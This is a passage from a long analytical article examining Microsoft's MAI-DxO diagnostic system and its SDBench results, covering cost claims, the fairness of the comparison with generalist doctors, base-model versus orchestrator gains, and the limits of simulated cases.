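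The large saving more likely refers to the 81% version. If the comparison was with GPT-5 alone, "less than half" means that version cost under $4,200 a case.

So 박 is more likely to be right about the comparison. Landymore may have combined two claims, one of a large saving over language models without the panel and one of a smaller saving over doctors. The doctors' average cost in the *Science* study would show which report is right, but no known report gives that figure.

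Whichever comparison Microsoft meant, the saving and the top score probably come from different versions of the system. They did in 2025, when the version that scored 85.5% cost 2.4 times as much per case as the doctors. Landymore gives the 83.2% score and then writes that the system "overall" achieved this at a half or a third of the cost, so a reader would assume that one version did both.

The expensive version looks better on cost per correct diagnosis. There it easily beat the doctors, because they spent less on each case but were wrong four times out of five. This is arguably the more sensible measure for cases this hard, since a cheap investigation saves little if it ends in the wrong diagnosis.

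### What the prices leave out

All these dollar amounts are estimates from the benchmark's price list. Nori and colleagues included cost mainly to discourage a system from ordering every scan available. They offered the totals as a consistent way to compare doctors and programs, not as exact clinical expenses. EconoTimes told its readers that the calculations "do not represent hospital spending or savings observed in practice".

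Ordering a test ends the visit, so going back to the patient with another question adds another $300 visit charge, even though doing so after a surprising result is good practice. Someone who orders four tests one at a time and goes back with a question after each pays for five visits, or $1,500, instead of the $300 they would pay by asking everything at the start.

Space Daily lists other things the 2025 cost measure could not capture, including discomfort, waiting times, whether a hospital can do the test at all, and the risk of an invasive procedure. For example, MAI-DxO ordered a biopsy for the 63-year-old woman with Erdheim-Chester disease. The benchmark added a charge and gave the result immediately, but a real patient would have had a needle put in beside her kidney and then waited for the laboratory.

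The totals also leave out treatment after the diagnosis, as well as the harm and expense of treating someone for the wrong disease. Leaving out the harm and expense of wrong treatment favours the doctors, because they were wrong more often in this study.

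## Was the comparison with doctors fair?

TechCrunch's reporter objected that Microsoft had compared the system with the wrong doctors. 박, who relayed the objection to Korean readers, wrote that the doctors were internists or general practitioners, while in a real hospital specialists or teams make diagnoses this difficult. Fox News later gave much the same warning.

Microsoft's researchers don't dispute the facts. In the 2025 preprint, Nori and colleagues wrote that generalists might refer such cases to specialists, and that it is unrealistic to expect any one doctor to master the full range of them. The disagreement is about how much this weakens the result.

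### Who the doctors were

According to the preprint, which has the fullest account of the doctors, Microsoft recruited 21 who practised in the United States or Britain. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. Their median experience was 12 years. Fortune (2025) reported a range of five to 20 years, but the preprint's figures imply that about a quarter of the doctors had at least 24.

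Each doctor diagnosed about 36 cases, all from the 56 newest in the NEJM set. Together they made 764 diagnoses, about 14 per case. The system's main scores cover all 304 cases, not just those 56. This difference probably didn't put the doctors at a disadvantage, because the AI models tended to do better on the 56 newest cases than on the full set.

The doctors spent an average of 11.8 minutes on a case, asking 6.6 questions and ordering 7.2 tests. That is less than a minute per request, including reading the replies. They had no time limit, but Nori and colleagues asked them to complete as many cases as possible during the study period, which gave them a reason to hurry. Doctors who ran up higher costs tended to be right more often. Haste may therefore have led some of them to wrong answers, though a correlation among 21 people is weak evidence. None of the known coverage mentions whether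 Microsoft paid the doctors or rewarded them for accuracy.

The best of them got 41% of the cases right, about twice the average.

The coverage gives few details about the doctors in the *Science* study. According to a Chinese-language feature by 字母榜, they came mainly from general practice and general internal medicine, and each worked alone. No known report gives their number, their experience or the time they took.

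### The criticism in 2025

For the preprint, Microsoft barred the doctors from nearly everything they would consult at work. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* listed search engines, specialists, colleagues, textbooks and AI as barred. Fortune reported in July 2025 that Microsoft's team had acknowledged such restrictions, and added that these limits could have held the doctors back.

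Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy made a more pointed criticism that September in *AI vs doctors*, a post on the blog of BMJ Leader, a journal about leadership in health care. They objected that the doctors had lacked textbooks, imaging resources, colleagues and real-time feedback, and considered 21 generalists too few to support broad conclusions about how well humans diagnose.

The complaints about textbooks and colleagues are fair. The one about imaging is weaker, since the doctors could order any scan and read a description of the result, though they couldn't examine the pictures. They also got feedback from test results as they ordered each test, but SDBench has no treatment stage, and a patient's failure to improve on a treatment is often the first sign that the diagnosis was wrong.

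Having only 21 doctors does little to weaken the comparison. They averaged 19.9%, the best scored 41%, and nobody could score below zero, so the standard deviation of their scores was at most √(21.1 × 19.9), or about 20.5 points. Dividing that by √21 and multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of error of about nine points at most. A much larger group of similar doctors would probably have scored below 30% on the same cases, while the system's best version scored 85.5%. The margin of error doesn't account for which doctors Microsoft recruited, and a group with more hospital doctors might have done better.

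### What the reference materials changed

The *Science* study addresses the complaint about textbooks by including doctors who could look things up. They scored 36.1%, about 14 points more than doctors who could not, which closes a little under a quarter of the gap with MAI-DxO. No known report makes clear whether the same doctors worked under both conditions. If not, some of the improvement may come from differences between the two groups.

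Internet access also brings back the risk that doctors found the published answer, or an AI-written search summary that hinted at it. It isn't clear from the known coverage how the researchers dealt with this in the new study. If any doctors found an answer that way, the doctors' 36.1% overstates what generalists can work out with ordinary references, and the system's real lead is larger.

The doctors with references also spent more, an average of $4,725 a case according to 字母榜, about 60% above the 2025 doctors' average. The version of MAI-DxO that scored 83.2% spent $5,430, only 15% more than they did, so lower spending can't explain the doctors' lower score. A version with a budget scored 80.9% and spent $2,241, less than half the doctors' average. Landymore's claim that MAI-DxO saves a lot of money compared with doctors therefore holds for the budgeted version, although the 2025 costs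 had made it look doubtful.

### What the doctors still lacked

Even with references, the doctors had no colleagues to ask. The preprint illustrates the problem with the example of a patient who has a complex, undiagnosed cancer. A primary care doctor would form some first ideas and refer the patient to an oncologist, who would oversee the advanced tests. In SDBench the generalist has to do both jobs, and Nori and colleagues concede that a generalist "would not typically manage" the later steps.

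Microsoft's comparison was also somewhat uneven, because the version of MAI-DxO with the best score in 2025 combined the work of several simulated panels on each case, while the doctors were scored individually. Each case had about 14 answers from doctors, so the researchers could count how often the most common answer was right and how often at least one doctor was right. These figures would be easy to calculate, but they would give only a first estimate of what a real team can do, because colleagues talk to each other and a hospital team includes specialists.

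However, contrasting an AI panel with a lone doctor can also lead readers to overestimate how much the panel contributed to the AI's lead. GPT-5 scored 78.9% on the NEJM cases without a panel, so most of the lead would have remained if Microsoft had compared one model with one doctor.

Neither the doctors nor MAI-DxO could see or touch a patient. This probably put the doctors at a greater disadvantage, since a language model works from text anyway, while a doctor learns a good deal from how someone looks, moves and breathes. But the gatekeeper also made the doctors' work easier by answering in clinical language, where a real patient might be vague or leave out something important. It is hard to tell which effect was larger.

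The text interface probably handicapped the doctors as well. They had to type every request and name each test precisely. MAI-DxO's developers had the 248 older NEJM cases to work with before testing it on the newest 56, and one of the panel's characters checks that test names are valid. The doctors are not known to have had comparable practice. Still, unfamiliarity can't explain much of the gap. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, received only a short set of instructions and scored 49.3%, eight points above the best doctor. Its tests and visits cost slightly less than the average doctor's.

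### Doctors working with the AI

Neither version of the study is known to have included doctors who worked with the system. Nori and colleagues said they barred the doctors from using chatbots in 2025 to measure the doctors' own ability. This makes sense for a contest between doctors and AI, but Microsoft described its technology as a "complement to doctors", and Fortune quoted King as saying that AI would help doctors reach diagnoses faster. To test that claim, researchers would have to give the system to some doctors and compare them with others who work without it.

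Carvalho and colleagues expect doctors and AI to do best together, and write that the evidence consistently favours the combination over either alone. However, the title of the one paper they cite for this is about language models conversing with one another rather than with doctors.

A doctor working with the system might catch its mistakes, but might also reject its correct answers. On the NEJM cases, the system was right more than 80% of the time and doctors with references less than 40%, so a doctor who often overruled the system could easily make the result worse than if it had worked alone. The result may depend as much on how doctors decide when to trust the system as on how accurate it is.

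### The case for choosing generalists

Nori and colleagues recruited generalists because the NEJM cases cover so many kinds of illness. In its June 2025 post, Microsoft AI contrasted family doctors, who manage a wide range of conditions, with specialists such as rheumatologists, who concentrate on one area. A rheumatologist might do very well on a case of inflamed joints but have no advantage with the patient who drank hand sanitiser.

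Giving each case to the right specialist would create a different problem, because the choice of specialist would be a clue. A kidney doctor who receives a case from the researchers can guess that the kidneys are involved. In practice, someone has to work that out first, often a generalist. A fairer design might let generalists consult specialists they choose, with a charge for each consultation, as SDBench already does for tests.

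Generalists are also the doctors most patients see first, and in some places the only ones available. According to the preprint, better accuracy could be especially useful in remote and under-resourced settings. Patients there lack the options of a large teaching hospital, so their realistic alternative to the system may well be one generalist with a textbook and an internet connection, which is close to what the *Science* study tested.

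TechCrunch's objection is weaker for the emergency cases, which are closer to hospital generalists' daily work. The system still led by 33.5 points there. Emergency physicians would have been an even better match, but the known coverage doesn't mention any among the doctors.

### Which conclusions the comparisons support

For each group of doctors, the table gives the conclusion that a clear win by the system would support. All the completed comparisons took place in simulation.

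| Compared with | Done? | What a win would support |
|---|---|---|
| A generalist working from memory | Yes, in 2025 and 2026 | The system solves difficult cases better than an unaided generalist |
| A generalist with references | Yes, in 2026 | The lead remains when the generalist can look things up |
| A generalist on emergency cases | Yes, in 2026 | The lead extends to more typical hospital illnesses |
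| Specialists or a hospital team | No | The system diagnoses hard cases better than a well-staffed hospital |
| Doctors using the system, against doctors without it | No | The system makes doctors more accurate |

Headlines about beating "real doctors" suggest the fourth conclusion, which Microsoft has not tested. 字母榜 was more careful in its feature, concluding only that the AI panel had beaten human doctors working alone. It also reported that researchers in the planned hospital study will compare the system's performance with doctors' independent assessments. That design would include real patients but would not show whether doctors do better with the system than without it.

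## How much of the result is owed to the orchestrator?

Most of the system's lead over doctors came from OpenAI's GPT-5, not from Microsoft's panel. Yesil argued this on the day of publication but gave no figures for any base model. Begeek's *DxO* (2026), a French report published two days later, gave figures for three models and reported limited gains from the orchestrator on emergency cases.

The sources that agree about base models probably did not all reach that view independently. A report by the Chinese site IT之家, which 凤凰网 carried on 23 October, makes the point in nearly the same words as TechCrunch, and Begeek raises the same reservations in much the same order.

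### Scores with and without the panel

The first six rows of the table come from the *Science* study, as Begeek and 字母榜 reported it, and the last three come from the 2025 preprint. Costs are estimated averages per case. A dash means no known report gives the figure.

| Cases | Base model and version of MAI-DxO | Model alone | With MAI-DxO | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEJM | GPT-5, no spending limit | 78.9%, $8,409 | 83.2%, $5,430 | 4.3 |
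| NEJM | GPT-5, budgeted | 78.9%, $8,409 | 80.9%, $2,241 | 2.0 |
| NEJM | GPT-5.5 | about 72% | almost 87%, slightly cheaper | about 15 |
| NEJM | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | almost 69% | about 22 |
| Emergency | GPT-5 | – | 80.3%, cost almost unchanged | almost none |
| Emergency | GPT-5.5 | – | – | almost none |
| NEJM, 2025 | o3, no spending limit | 78.6%, $7,850 | 81.9%, $4,735 | 3.3 |
| NEJM, 2025 | o3, cost-conscious | 78.6%, $7,850 | 79.9%, $2,397 | 1.3 |
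| NEJM, 2025 | o3, ensemble | 78.6%, $7,850 | 85.5%, $7,184 | 6.9 |

Yeşil is right about the result that made the headlines. The system outscored doctors who had reference materials by 47.1 points, and GPT-5 alone accounts for 42.8 of those points, or about nine-tenths. On the emergency cases, GPT-5 alone accounts for almost all of the lead.

His claim doesn't hold for every model. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller and cheaper Google model, scored only about 10 points above the doctors on its own, and the panel added about 22 more. Even with the panel, it was about 10 points behind GPT-5 alone. On these figures, a hospital choosing between a better model and a better orchestrator would do well to start with the model.

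The highest reported score is GPT-5.5's, at almost 87%, although the headlines used GPT-5's 83%.

The 4.3-point gain with GPT-5 amounts to a net 13 of the 304 cases. GPT-5 took the same cases with and without the panel, so how much of the gain could be luck depends on how many cases it got right under only one of the two conditions. If it got 13 cases right only with the panel and none only without it, luck would be very unlikely to explain the gain. If those counts were 30 and 17, the gain would just miss the usual 95% standard for ruling out chance. No known report gives this breakdown.

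Nori and colleagues ran a test of this kind for the preprint. MAI-DxO without a spending limit raised accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points across the models, and the gains were statistically significant for all of them except OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. With o3, MAI-DxO got only ten more cases right than o3 alone. The ensemble version's gain with o3 was larger and statistically significant.

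The panel improved cost more than accuracy. With GPT-5 and no spending limit, it cut the estimated cost of a case by 35%. The budgeted version cut it by 73% and was still two points more accurate than GPT-5 alone. Yeşil's comment covers only accuracy, so it leaves out the savings, which are probably the panel's main contribution when the base model is strong.

### How a panel can improve on its own model

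One model plays all five doctors, so the panel adds no medical knowledge and can only change how the model uses the knowledge it already has.

A model trained on information about a disease may still fail to include it among the possible diagnoses. In April 2026, Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* reported on a study from Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group. Its researchers gave 21 general models 29 standard cases in stages. Every model got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time, but the models were poor at listing the diseases that might explain the symptoms. MAI-DxO makes its model keep such a list and argue against the first entry, which gives a less obvious disease a better chance of staying on the list until a test can confirm it.

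Nori and colleagues suggest another reason this helps. The final stage of training prepares models for general use, which may leave them with habits that suit everyday questions better than a long medical investigation. The panel's instructions may override some of those habits.

The savings come partly from choosing tests differently. In the cases that Nori and colleagues reviewed, o3 alone ordered tests that were reasonable for the diagnoses it was considering, but it didn't look for those that would resolve the most uncertainty for the money. 字母榜 gives the example of two diseases that both fit a patient's symptoms, where a test that can't tell them apart is of little use, whatever its result. The panel also looks for questions that could replace a test. The budgeted version saves more because the panel can also cancel tests after seeing their prices.

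The timing of requests also affects cost. The researchers ran MAI-DxO with o3 on the 56 newest cases, first allowing several requests per turn and then only one. Accuracy was 83.9% both ways, but the average cost fell from $5,084 to $3,991 with single requests. One likely reason is that an early result can make the next test unnecessary. The researchers used the more expensive method for their main results because it was more realistic. Patients don't want to come back for a separate blood sample each time.

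The ensemble version runs MAI-DxO repeatedly on each case. A language model can take a different path each time, so a disease missed in one run may turn up in another. MAI-DxO with o3 was right 81.9% of the time. If three such runs made mistakes independently, the majority would be right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), where p = 0.819, or about 91% of the time. The ensemble scored 85.5%, which suggests that the runs often failed on the same cases. This comparison is rough because the ensemble used a final panel instead of a majority vote.

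The costs also suggest that the runs were alike. After the researchers allowed for duplicates, the tests from all the runs together cost only 52% more than those from a single run. If the runs had ordered entirely different tests, even two would have cost about twice as much as one.

Running the panel costs very little by comparison. Nori and colleagues put the price of the computing at about 15 cents a case.

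In its 2025 post, Microsoft AI also argued that orchestrators would make medical AI safer, more transparent and easier to audit. SDBench's scores don't measure any of these qualities. A doctor can check a record of the panel's arguments, but the reasons a model writes down may not be the real causes of its answer.

### Why the gain varies so much

Gains shrink near a perfect score, as Microsoft's researchers pointed out to TechCrunch, but that explains only part of the pattern. If it explained all of it, the panel should have removed roughly the same share of each model's mistakes. Instead, it removed about a fifth of GPT-5's mistakes on the NEJM cases, about two-fifths of Gemini 2.5 Flash's and about half of GPT-5.5's.

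GPT-5 probably makes fewer of the mistakes that the panel is good at catching. OpenAI trained it, like o3, to work through a problem before answering, and a model that already compares several diseases gains less from being told to do so. Nori and colleagues similarly think that weaker models benefit most, because the panel supplies a method those models lack.

GPT-5.5's results are harder to explain. OpenAI released it in April 2026, eight months after GPT-5, yet it scored about seven points lower on its own and almost four points higher with the panel. So the panel's gain isn't always smaller with a newer model. The result also gives some support to the preprint's claim that a hospital with an orchestrator doesn't need to adopt each new release.

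The emergency cases better challenge the explanation about perfect scores. The panel made almost no difference there, so GPT-5 alone must have scored close to 80%, much as it did on the NEJM cases. That left about as many mistakes for the panel to correct, and it corrected hardly any of them.

The most likely reason is that the two sets of cases produce different kinds of mistake. In the cases the New England Journal prints, the obvious answer is often wrong, so a panel member who argues against it is useful. In an ordinary emergency admission, the first suspicion is more often right, and arguing against it achieves little. The remaining errors may come from incomplete records or a debatable recorded diagnosis, which discussion can't fix. The panel may have saved little money because the usual tests for common illnesses are fairly cheap and hard to do without.

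An earlier study also suggests that a model doesn't need a panel to beat doctors on emergency cases. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026), which mentions no orchestrator, reports that an OpenAI model given patients' profiles and histories made a correct or close to correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians.

Begeek's claim of a "limited" gain in emergencies therefore holds, and the gain was in fact almost zero. If Microsoft wants hospitals to use the system in emergency departments, this result matters more than the comparison on difficult cases.

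### Was the model alone given a fair chance?

All these gains depend on how well the model did without the panel, where Microsoft gave it little help. The preprint includes the full instructions, which tell the model to order tests and ask questions until it can make a diagnosis, and explain how to format each request. They don't mention money, or tell the model to consider alternatives or doubt its first idea. According to Begeek, GPT-5 also worked from a simple prompt in the *Science* study.

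Some of the saving may therefore come simply from asking the model to save money. A useful further test would give GPT-5 the panel's advice (keep three diseases in mind, look for evidence against the leading one, and prefer cheap tests) without the five characters. If GPT-5 then matched MAI-DxO, the gain would be due to the advice rather than the panel format. No known report describes such a test.

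The simple prompt might also explain why GPT-5.5 scored poorly without the panel. A prompt that works well for one model can work less well for its successor, for example if the newer model stops investigating sooner. In that case, part of the panel's 15-point gain would come from making up for a bad prompt.

*Doctorina MedBench* (2026) compared plain GPT-5 with a system called AI Doctor on 254 invented cases. AI Doctor diagnosed 91.3% correctly and GPT-5 86.6%, a gap of 4.7 points, close to the 4.3 points in Microsoft's study. But plain GPT-5 usually answered right after reading the opening description. It averaged less than one exchange with the patient per case, while AI Doctor averaged almost 12. Part of the gap may therefore reflect how few questions GPT-5 asked.

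AI Doctor's advantage was much larger on other measures, at 17 points for treatment and 23 points for listing possible diagnoses. SDBench scores neither, so it could understate what an orchestrator adds to a strong model.

*MDIA* (2026) found a similarly small gain on HealthBench Professional, an OpenAI test that doesn't involve step-by-step diagnosis. A version with several cooperating agents scored 0.617 out of 1, and an earlier single-agent version scored 0.578. Their uncertainty ranges overlap.

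### How old the models were, and what newer ones can do

The preprint tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, DeepSeek and xAI, and its main model was o3. The *Science* study also covered models from several companies, and Сизов reported that GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 did best. By December 2026, GPT-5.5 was about eight months old, GPT-5 was 16 months old, Gemini 2.5 Flash was about a year and a half old, o3 was 20 months old, and GPT-4o was two and a half years old.

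There are no known published SDBench scores for models newer than GPT-5.5. *GraphDx* (2026), by outside researchers, compared MAI-DxO's design with plain models and a new diagnostic agent in a different simulated clinic, keeping the simulated patient, test results and judge the same for all three. This is a good way to isolate what an orchestrator adds, but the base models were DeepSeek-V3, Kimi-k2 and Llama-3.3, all first released before GPT-5.

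The closest test of newer models is *KlinikeBench* (September 2026). It tested 31 models on 333 interactive tasks and checked both their diagnoses and how they reached them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 diagnosed 90.7% correctly. The cases differ from SDBench's, so this doesn't show that it would beat MAI-DxO's 83.2%. But an orchestrator has little room to improve the final answer when a model is this accurate without one.

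The same model met all the benchmark's requirements in only 29.4% of tasks. It asked most of the necessary questions but scored just 44.1% for carrying out the required clinical actions. The 31 models averaged 73.6% for diagnosis and 27.9% for those actions.

MAI-DxO's panel is not meant to make a model more thorough, though an orchestrator could in principle do that. One of the panel's five doctors can veto an expensive test, and none is responsible for making sure that the examination is complete. SDBench rewards a system for reaching the right answer with fewer or cheaper tests, whereas *KlinikeBench* penalises it for skipping a required step.

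## What do past and simulated cases leave out?

All of Microsoft's scores come from old cases that software replayed, and reporters raised this limit more often than any other. *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026), in the Dutch health-technology publication ICT&health, called the test a "controlled medical challenge". IBTimes UK described "controlled simulation conditions", and Begeek told French readers that the real test was only now beginning, in hospital. EconoTimes was the most specific, writing that the scores don't show whether the system would improve decisions in a hospital.

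Simulation involves several problems, some more serious than others, though these reports treat it as a single weakness. A flaw that makes the test easier for everyone raises all the scores and may not change the system's lead over doctors. That lead would be in doubt if a flaw helped only the language model, for instance because its training data included the answers.

### Cases that make good lessons

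The 304 difficult cases that Nori and colleagues at Microsoft used were consecutive, so the researchers could not leave out those the system found hard. But doctors and editors had already selected the cases by deciding which patients would make a good lesson.

The diagnoses include common diseases, such as Covid-19 pneumonia, as well as rare ones, because a common disease is worth teaching when it presents unusually. The first guess is likely to be wrong in both kinds of case, which suits a system designed to challenge its own diagnoses.

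The developers could also have unintentionally fitted the panel to these puzzles. Nori and colleagues acknowledged this risk and used the 56 hidden cases to check for it. MAI-DxO did about as well on those, so the developers had not simply tuned it to particular cases. But the hidden cases came from the same journal series, so good results on them can't show that the design suits other kinds of patients. The emergency cases test that better, and on them the panel added almost nothing to GPT-5's accuracy.

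The new scores may mix cases familiar to the developers with hidden ones. According to the SDBench release page, published results combine the validation and test sets. In 2025 the validation set was the 248 cases that the developers had worked with.

SDBench's teaching cases also leave out patients who go home from hospital with unexplained symptoms, because the benchmark scores diagnoses against a known answer. A doctor or program therefore can't earn credit for recognising that the evidence is insufficient for a diagnosis.

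Its accuracy score also counts all wrong answers the same, whether they are in the right general category or would probably lead to harmful care. Two systems with the same accuracy could therefore differ a good deal in how dangerous their mistakes are.

### Healthy people and false alarms

None of the patients in the NEJM cases turned out to be healthy or to have something harmless. Nori and colleagues wrote in the 2025 preprint that they therefore "could not measure false positive rates", meaning how often the system would diagnose a disease in someone who doesn't have it. A program that never told a patient there was nothing to worry about would not score any lower on these cases.

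We can learn only a little about this from the system's errors. It was wrong in about 51 of the NEJM cases, and in many of those it presumably named a disease the patient did not have. But those patients were all ill and needed investigating anyway, and a false alarm does more harm to someone who would otherwise have been sent home.

The share of alarms that are false depends heavily on who the patients are. Suppose a system flags a disease in 90% of the people who have it and in 5% of those who don't. The table applies these invented rates to 10,000 patients in two settings.

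| | Hospital ward for puzzling cases | Family doctor's practice |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 2,500 (1 in 4) | 10 (1 in 1,000) |
| Correct alarms | 2,250 | 9 |
| False alarms | 375 | about 500 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 86% | about 2% |

The system is equally good at telling sick people from healthy ones in both columns. Most of its alarms on the ward are correct, but in the family practice about 55 people would get a false alarm for each one who had the disease.

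MAI-DxO could in principle account for how rare a disease is, because "Dr. Hypothesis" gives each disease a probability, and a rare disease should start with a low one. No one knows whether those probabilities are sensible for an ordinary patient with a cough. The designers worked on cases in which unusual explanations were often right.

The cost figures have the same gap, because all the estimated savings come from patients with an illness to find. Many people with minor complaints need no tests, so a system that spends less than doctors on difficult cases might still spend more than they would on a patient with a headache.

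This omission probably favours MAI-DxO in the comparison with doctors. Generalists spend much of their working day deciding who doesn't need tests, and SDBench doesn't score that skill. MAI-DxO might be good at it too, but neither set of cases would show this.

### How far the emergency cases help

No editor chose the emergency cases for teaching, so they avoid one kind of selection. But Landymore reported that they are all "emergency department-to-admission encounters", so a doctor had already decided that each patient was ill enough to stay. Most people who go to an emergency department go home the same day, and the cases don't include them.

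MIMIC-IV-ED, the database behind these cases, includes patients who went home. Microsoft could have used some of them to estimate the false-alarm rate without waiting for a hospital study. One likely obstacle is that short visits produce little documentation. The gatekeeper would have had to invent much of the evidence, and the correct diagnosis might have been little more than the doctor's impression that day.

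The database records more than 400,000 emergency visits, so the 325 cases are fewer than one in a thousand, and the way Microsoft's researchers chose them could affect the scores considerably. Records selected for having one clear diagnosis would make an easier test than a random draw of admitted patients, which would include people with several illnesses at once. Neither the release page nor any known news report explains how the researchers chose the cases.

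The source of the correct diagnoses is also unclear. The researchers could have used the hospital's billing codes, the treating doctors' final notes or a fresh review by other physicians. Billing codes are the least reliable of these, because hospitals assign them to get paid. Nori and colleagues describe the records as close in form to discharge summaries, so the final notes are a reasonable guess.

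If so, an answer on these cases counts as correct when it matches the hospital's diagnosis. Teaching cases have usually been examined much more closely, and often a pathologist has confirmed the disease. If the hospital's diagnosis were wrong in one emergency case in ten, even a perfect diagnostician would score only about 90%. Such errors would lower the doctors' scores as well as the system's, so they are unlikely to have created the 33.5-point lead.

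Both sets of cases also come from Boston hospitals. The journal's cases are from Massachusetts General Hospital, and the emergency records are from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, where Microsoft plans its study with patients. Some patients fell ill elsewhere, including one in the journal's cases who was first seen at a hospital in Argentina. But both Boston hospitals are well-equipped teaching hospitals with thorough records, and a small rural hospital would have had fewer test results to record.

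The emergency result does not independently confirm the first one. EconoTimes pointed out that the two sets of cases were parts of one benchmark, "rather than separate studies". They share a gatekeeper and a judge, so any fault in those would affect both scores.

### Had the models already read the answers?

Companies train language models on huge amounts of text, which might include the journal's cases. A model trained on a case could recall the diagnosis from the opening sentences, without needing the answers to its questions. The journal keeps the cases behind a paywall, but Nori and colleagues accepted that some models' training data might still include them.

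The 56 hidden cases also helped check whether the models were recalling cases from their training data. They date from 2024 and 2025, and most appeared after that data ended. If the models had relied heavily on memory, they should have done worse on cases they could not have read. But in one experiment, MAI-DxO with o3 scored 83.9% on the 56 cases, slightly more than the 81.9% it scored on the full set, and AI models in general tended to do better on the newer cases.

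This check could have missed a small effect. With only 56 cases, the margin of error on 83.9% is nearly ten points either way. The newer cases may also be easier for AI models, which could hide a drop that came from having no remembered answers to use.

But memory could explain the system's lead only if the system had memorised most of the cases. Suppose the version that scored 83.2% in the *Science* study had memorised the answers to a share *m* of the cases, and did no better on the rest than doctors with reference materials, who scored 36.1%. Then *m* + (1 − *m*) × 0.361 = 0.832, which makes *m* about 0.74, or some 224 of the 304 cases. A model that had memorised that many would do far worse on cases it had never seen, and the 2025 check found no such drop.

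However, that check involved older models. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are newer, so their training data could include more of the cases. A new check would need cases published after each model's training ended, and no known report describes one for the *Science* study. GPT-5.5's score is mild evidence against memorisation. Its training data was the most likely to include the published answers, yet without the panel it scored about seven points lower than GPT-5.

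Only approved researchers can obtain the emergency cases, so those records are much less likely to have ended up in a model's training data. MAI-DxO still scored 80.3% on them. The two sets of cases differ in difficulty, so their scores aren't directly comparable, but the result is some evidence against the idea that the system was mostly remembering answers.

### When the answer is not in the file

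The *Science* version of the benchmark still includes made-up findings. Nori and colleagues write on the benchmark's release page that the gatekeeper returns a "realistic synthetic result" when a case lacks the requested information.

In one of the journal's cases, for example, a 52-year-old man in Argentina had a fever, lungs that were failing to supply enough oxygen, cloudy patches on his chest scans and an unusually high proportion of red cells in his blood. Suppose a doctor taking the test asks whether he keeps parrots, which can pass on a lung infection called psittacosis, but the published account never mentions birds.

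Under the researchers' first design, a doctor would have learned from the reply "Not Available" that birds played no part in the published case. Real consultations don't provide such clues, and this one could also discourage a reasonable line of questioning.

The file doesn't mention birds, so in the current design the gatekeeper writes an answer that fits the rest of the case, probably that the man has had no contact with them. The doctor then considers psittacosis less likely, as they would if a real patient had said no.

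But a real man might own a parrot that had nothing to do with his illness. Patients have irrelevant symptoms and habits, and laboratory tests produce odd results by chance. Laboratories usually set the normal range for a blood test so that about 5% of healthy people fall outside it. If a healthy person had seven independent tests, roughly the number that doctors in the 2025 study ordered per case, the chance of at least one abnormal result would be 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%. A gatekeeper that makes every invented result fit the case will probably produce fewer of these false leads.

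Findings from the file don't have this problem because they came from actual patients, but the invented ones may be too tidy. Since the gatekeeper knows the diagnosis, an invented "no" about parrots is still a small hint, though a less obvious one than "Not Available". Doctors and programs both receive such hints, but the hints may help MAI-DxO more, because it is designed to look for evidence against its leading diagnosis and benefits when every wrong idea gets a clear "no".

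In the preprint, the gatekeeper ran on o4-mini and the system's main base model was o3, both made by OpenAI. Models from one company may represent a typical case of a disease in similar ways, so results invented by one could be especially easy for the other to interpret. An outside group with access to the cases should be able to use the public code to test whether the scores change when the gatekeeper runs on another company's model.

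Nori and colleagues had doctors check the gatekeeper's real and invented replies for leaks, but not for results that were too tidy.

A check of 508 replies found no leaks, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 0.6%, by a common rule of thumb that divides 3 by the number checked. Doctors made about 14 requests per case, so at that rate around 8% of cases would contain a leak. Even if every leak led straight to the right answer, the effect would be small compared with the system's 47-point lead over doctors with references. It would be larger than the panel's 4.3-point gain over GPT-5 alone, although leaks would have helped GPT-5 alone as well.

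This review also came before the emergency cases. A discharge summary is usually less detailed than a teaching case several pages long, so the gatekeeper probably has to invent more for emergency patients. It is not clear from the known coverage whether doctors also checked the gatekeeper's replies for those patients.

Microsoft could find out how much the invented findings matter, because its transcripts label each reply as real or synthetic. If MAI-DxO were much more accurate when the decisive results were invented, that would suggest the gatekeeper was making the cases too easy. That explanation would be less likely if accuracy were about the same when those results were real.

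### The case for a simulation

Microsoft's researchers defend SDBench mainly by comparing it with earlier exam-style tests. Unlike multiple-choice questions, SDBench doesn't list possible answers. With five options, someone who knows no medicine can get 20% by guessing, and the options may suggest a disease that the person would never have thought of.

Exams can also hide a model's failure to ask for information it needs. In SDBench, o3 had to request details itself, and it didn't ask about the hand sanitiser that one patient had drunk. An exam question would probably have mentioned the hand sanitiser in its summary, and o3 might then have answered correctly.

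The scores also separate the models better than the older multiple-choice tests do, because the best models now get nearly everything right on those. Nori and colleagues found that off-the-shelf models scored between 30% and 50% on SDBench when they ordered few tests, and between 70% and 79% when they ordered many. The researchers think the weaker models considered too few diseases, so they never ordered the tests that would have revealed the right one. The more thorough models were also more capable in general, so extra testing probably doesn't account for the whole difference.

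A simulation also lets researchers compare doctors and programs on the same case. In 2025, about 14 doctors diagnosed each of the 56 newest cases, all starting from the same few sentences. A real patient could not go through a first consultation 14 times, and some of the tests that the weaker doctors and programs ordered would have carried risks.

These are good reasons to prefer SDBench to an exam, but weaker reasons to treat it as a stand-in for a clinic. The researchers deliberately left out parts of a consultation. They describe the gatekeeper as an "oracle" about the patient, which answers accurately and never gets upset or confused. SDBench doesn't measure empathy, which researchers working on Google's AMIE had assessed in a separate study of their system. The simulated patient also doesn't get worse while the doctor or program waits for results, which is a significant omission for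 emergencies.

In the 2025 preprint, Nori and colleagues wrote that they didn't know whether the system's advantage on hard cases would extend to "common, everyday clinical conditions". The emergency cases provide part of the answer, because the system kept its lead over doctors on illnesses serious enough to need a hospital bed. The researchers also recommended testing MAI-DxO where diseases are as common as in routine practice and appear in the same ways. The emergency cases don't meet that description, because they include only patients whom a doctor had decided to admit.

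## Is the system ready for patients?

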